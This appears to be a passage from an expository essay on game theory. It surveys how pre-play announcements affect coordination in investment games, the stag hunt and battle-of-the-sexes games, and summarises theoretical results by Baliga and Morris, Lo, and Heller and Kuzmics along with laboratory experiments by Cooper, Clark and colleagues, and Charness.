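Without talk, neither firm invests. Even if every low-cost sender invested, the receiver's expected gain from investing would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. Both firms would gain if they could invest together whenever the sender's cost is low.

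Suppose first that x is −1, perhaps because one firm's new software is a nuisance to a partner. Then the sender can truthfully announce its cost, and both firms invest if that cost is low. A low-cost sender gets 9 by telling the truth and would get 0 by claiming a high cost. A high-cost sender gets 0 by telling the truth and would get the spillover of −1 by claiming a low cost.

Now let x be +1. A high-cost sender that claims a low cost gets 1 instead of 0, so it makes the claim, and the receiver can no longer trust it. Neither firm invests in any equilibrium, even though joint investment is now worth 11 to each low-cost firm instead of 9. Talk fails because the spillover to the high-cost sender is positive. It would still work if x were negative for that type and positive for everyone else.

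Baliga and Morris give general conditions for each outcome. They call a game self-signaling if, whatever action the sender takes, she wants the receiver to choose his best reply to it. Suppose this holds for every type of sender, her private information affects only her own payoffs, and the action each type would most like to commit to is part of an equilibrium. Then there is an equilibrium in which she reveals her type and both play accordingly.

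The commitment condition also matters. If x is −11 for a low-cost sender, joint investment gives it −1, and it would prefer that neither firm invest. It therefore pretends to have a high cost, although the receiver would like to invest.

Talk cannot influence the receiver's choice if he has only two actions and every type of sender prefers the same one, whatever she does herself. If one message made him more likely to take that action than another did, every type would send the first message, so all the messages that senders use must have the same effect on him.

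This result is fragile, and Baliga and Morris show by example that some communication can survive if any of its conditions changes.

- The receiver has three actions, and every type ranks them R, then C, then L. One message leads him to choose R with probability 4/5 and L with probability 1/5, and the other leads to C for certain. All types agree about the three actions, but they can differ about a gamble, so their messages can differ too.
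- The receiver also has private information, and it is correlated with the sender's. One message reassures one kind of receiver, and another message reassures the other kind. Each sender uses the message that works on the kind she thinks she is more likely to face.
- Both firms talk. Costs are 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and x is 1. Low-cost and high-cost firms send one message, and medium-cost firms send another. Nobody invests if the messages differ. If they match, every firm invests except the high-cost ones.

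In the third example, a firm that sends the message shared by low-cost and high-cost firms has a 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 chance that its partner invests. A firm that sends the other message has only a 1/3 chance, but its partner is certain to invest if both send that message. A high-cost firm prefers the first message because it wants the larger chance that its partner invests. A medium-cost firm must be 90 percent sure of its partner before it invests, so it prefers the second. Without talk, a medium-cost firm would never invest, because a sixth of its possible partners never do.

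### Announcements in a shared language

These results come from equilibria in which messages have no meaning of their own. In *Language and Coordination Games*, Lo (2007) assumes that the players share a language, as Gordon and colleagues did for talk about types. The receiver may ignore the sender's announcement or take it literally, but never reverses its meaning. Lo then deletes weakly dominated strategies round by round.

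Suppose a couple is choosing between the opera and a club. Both want to be together, but the sender prefers the opera and the receiver prefers the club. The sender wants the receiver to go wherever she is going, so naming the other place can only hurt her. This rules out every strategy in which she says one thing and plans another, so the receiver does best by believing her. She therefore says "opera" and goes there, and he follows, although she has no private information and he would have preferred the club.

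In Aumann's stag hunt, the deletion stops after removing the message "rabbits". A sender wants the receiver to hunt stag whether the sender plans to hunt stag or rabbits, and so should say "stag" in either case. Because the receiver hears "stag" from both kinds of sender, he may reasonably believe or ignore it. Nothing more can be deleted, and every outcome remains possible, including the two players hunting different animals.

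Lo proves two general results. If each recommendation is self-committing and the game is self-signaling, the sender gets as much as she could by committing in advance. If each recommendation is self-committing but the sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way whatever she plans to do, Lo's procedure excludes only actions that no reasonable belief could justify. The second result supports Aumann without the high-cost type that Baliga and Morris needed, because a receiver who gives some weight to every remaining strategy already has to consider that the sender may not mean what she says.

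An announcement can also partly solve a coordination problem. In another of Lo's games, one partner wants to be where the other is, the other wants to be somewhere else, and both would rather go out than stay at home. The sender can't persuade the receiver to go to the opera in particular, but she can credibly tell him to go out, and after three rounds of deletion neither stays at home.

### Talking until nobody wants to talk again

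If one announcement leaves players with a poor equilibrium, they could go on talking. Heller and Kuzmics (2022), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, study equilibria that survive this opportunity, using a concept from Andreas Blume and Joel Sobel. An equilibrium is communication-proof if, after the players have exchanged messages, no further round of talk would let them move to another equilibrium that makes some types better off and none worse off. (A weaker version ignores moves to an equilibrium that more talk would upset in turn.)

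Two players each choose left or right. Each has a type u between 0 and 1, known only to her. She gets 1 − u if both choose left, u if both choose right, and 0 if they differ. Before choosing, they send each other messages at the same time. Two pedestrians walking toward each other face this problem if each has a private reason to prefer passing on one side.

Heller and Kuzmics prove that an equilibrium is communication-proof if and only if players never miscoordinate, they choose a side whenever both prefer it, and their messages reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly.

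An equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages and goes left fails because two players who both prefer right could find this out by talking, and going right only in that case would make nobody worse off. Equilibria in which players reveal how much they care fail for a different reason. They need something to stop a player with a mild preference from claiming a strong one. In Heller and Kuzmics's example, this is the risk of a clash, because two players who both claim strong preferences each follow their own taste. Once the players can talk again, they will avoid the clash, so a player with a mild preference can exaggerate without that risk.

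A pair whose custom is to go left whenever they disagree can end up with a much lower combined payoff than if they had gone right. If one player has type 0.9 and the other 0.45, going right gives them 1.35 between them and going left gives them 0.65, but they will still go left.

The three properties determine everything except this fallback custom. The pair could always go left, always go right, or toss a coin, with each player adding a random 0 or 1 to their message and both going left if the digits differ and right if they match. All of these are communication-proof, so the players still have to coordinate on one. Heller and Kuzmics find a unique communication-proof equilibrium only when a few types will go one way regardless of what the other player does, and that equilibrium depends on how common those types are.

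Communication-proofness doesn't resolve Aumann's objection. When players have no private information, an equilibrium is communication-proof if no other equilibrium is better for everyone, so in the stag hunt the concept selects stag. But it assumes that players who see a better equilibrium can move to it together, which Aumann disputes. The problem doesn't arise for Heller and Kuzmics's players, because each gets 0 from a mismatch and so wants the other to believe her only if she intends to do what she announces.

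They also connect the concept to an evolutionary argument by Arthur Robson. In a population that always hunts rabbits, a few newcomers could recognize each other by an unused message, hunt stag together and hunt rabbits with everyone else. They would get 9 from each other and 7 from the rest, so their numbers would grow. But some players might, like Aumann's sender, send the message and then hunt rabbits. These impostors would get 8 from each newcomer, who would get 0 from them. The newcomers would do better than the impostors only while they outnumbered them by more than seven to one, which is the same 7/8 threshold as before.

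### How often announcements lead to the better equilibrium

Russell Cooper and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment on the question in 1992. The safe action always paid 800, while the risky one paid 1,000 if both players took it and 0 otherwise. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs never reached the better equilibrium without talk, but reached it 53 percent of the time when one player announced a plan and 90 percent when both did. The experiment did not test Aumann's argument, because a player who intends to play safe gets 800 whatever the other does and so has no reason to mislead the other player.

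In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared Cooper's game with one in which the safe action pays 700 if the other player also takes it and 900 if the other player takes the risk. They had 160 people in Manchester play ten rounds, with a new opponent each round. In half of the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose". With Cooper's payoffs, talk raised the rate of efficient play from 2 to 70 percent. With the new payoffs, it raised that rate only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent, and mismatches rose from 27 to 47 percent.

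Players made similar announcements in both games, and from the fourth round on, 88 percent of all announcements were of the risky action. Their actions differed between the games, as Aumann's argument predicts. When both players had announced the risky action, they took it more than 96 percent of the time with Cooper's payoffs but less than half the time with the other payoffs.

Charness got nearly the opposite result in Barcelona. His 252 participants played ten periods with changing partners, and in the main treatment one player in each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", followed by A or B. He used three versions of the stag hunt, the last with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten. After an announcement, pairs reached the better equilibrium 84, 88 and 86 percent of the time in the three versions. Without an announcement, the overall rate was 16 percent.

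The slips might have worked because people dislike breaking a written promise. Charness tested this with a prisoner's dilemma. Of the 79 percent of senders who announced that they would cooperate, only about one in ten did, so writing alone was not enough to make most of them keep their word.

| Experiment | Does a safe player want the other to take the risk? | No talk | One player talks | Both talk |
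|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, Cooper's payoffs | No | 2% | | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, new payoffs | Yes | 5.5% | | 18.5% |
| Charness, three stag hunts | Yes | 16% | 86% | |
| Charness, Clark's new payoffs | Yes | | 84% | |
| Charness, Cooper's payoffs | No | | 72% | |

### Why the results differ

Payoffs can't explain the gap between the Manchester and Barcelona results, because Charness also ran Clark and colleagues' new game and got 84 percent. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that a message on paper may be more convincing than one on a screen, and that students in the two cities may have expected different things of their partners. He couldn't tell which of these mattered.

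The third possibility deserves more weight than it may seem to, because both trust and distrust in announcements can sustain themselves. In the version with Aumann's payoffs, 79 of the 89 senders who announced the risky action took it, or 89 percent. Believing the announcement is worthwhile for a receiver if at least 87.5 percent of these senders follow through, so the receivers were right to believe, though only narrowly. Clark and colleagues' new payoffs have the same threshold, but in Manchester only 45 percent of those who announced the risky action took it, so players who ignored the announcement were also right. Two populations with the same payoffs can therefore each have good reason to continue as they are, much as two populations can use opposite codes.

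The order of events also matters. In another treatment, Charness had senders record their action before they wrote the message, and the receivers knew this. Efficient play fell to 38 percent. Two of the six groups chose the risky action almost every time, two quickly settled on the safe one, and two remained mixed. Only 57 percent of the senders who announced the risky action had actually chosen it. This result supports Farrell's remark about timing but is hard to reconcile with standard theory, under which the order should make no difference because the receiver sees only the message either way. Zultan (2013) accounts for it by modeling the sender as two selves, one who acts and one who signals.

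Another explanation drops the assumption that players are in equilibrium. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* models players who reason a limited number of steps. A level-0 player picks an action at random and announces it truthfully, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Players who are indifferent between messages tell the truth.

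Without communication, everyone from level 1 upward hunts rabbits, the better reply to a random opponent. If one player announces an intention, a level-1 receiver believes it. A level-2 sender expects to be believed, so she says "stag" and hunts it. A level-2 receiver thinks he is facing a level-1 sender, who would announce rabbits. When he hears "stag" instead, he attributes the message to a truthful level-0 sender and hunts stag as well. Two players who reason at least two steps therefore always reach the better equilibrium. Aumann's argument fails here because the receiver suspects that the sender may be too simple to mislead him.

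In the model, two announcements can also do better or worse than one. When two level-1 players both talk, each announces something at random and then acts on what the other said, so they mismatch half the time. A second message further reassures more sophisticated players. If the population consists of levels 1 to 3, two-way talk gives higher payoffs in the stag hunt than one-way talk as long as fewer than two-thirds of players are at level 1.

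The evidence is mixed. Ellingsen and Östling report that Anthony Burton, Graham Loomes and Martin Sefton, using somewhat different payoffs from Cooper's, found that play was efficient 52 percent of the time with one announcement and only 34 percent with two. The most common strategy among the players whose full plans they recorded was to announce the risky action and take it only if the other player had announced it too. Results varied a lot between sessions in both experiments, so early rounds probably influenced later ones.

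When players prefer different equilibria, it is clearly better for only one of them to announce a plan. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues with a game like the one about the opera and the club, pairs coordinated 48 percent of the time without talk, 95 percent when one player could announce a plan, and 55 percent when both could. Two players who each announce their own favorite still haven't agreed on an equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin compare them to pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side as they try to pass each other.

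In McDaniel's *Coordination in games with incomplete information* (2011), pairs of players decided whether to enter a market. One player knew whether the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt and could announce a plan, while the other knew only the probabilities. Staying out was the better equilibrium in both versions of the stag hunt, but in one it was the riskier choice and the announcement was not self-signaling, while in the other it was the safer choice and the announcement was self-signaling. Talk benefited the informed player only in the low-risk version. Because risk and credibility changed together, the comparison can't separate the effect of Aumann's objection from that of caution.
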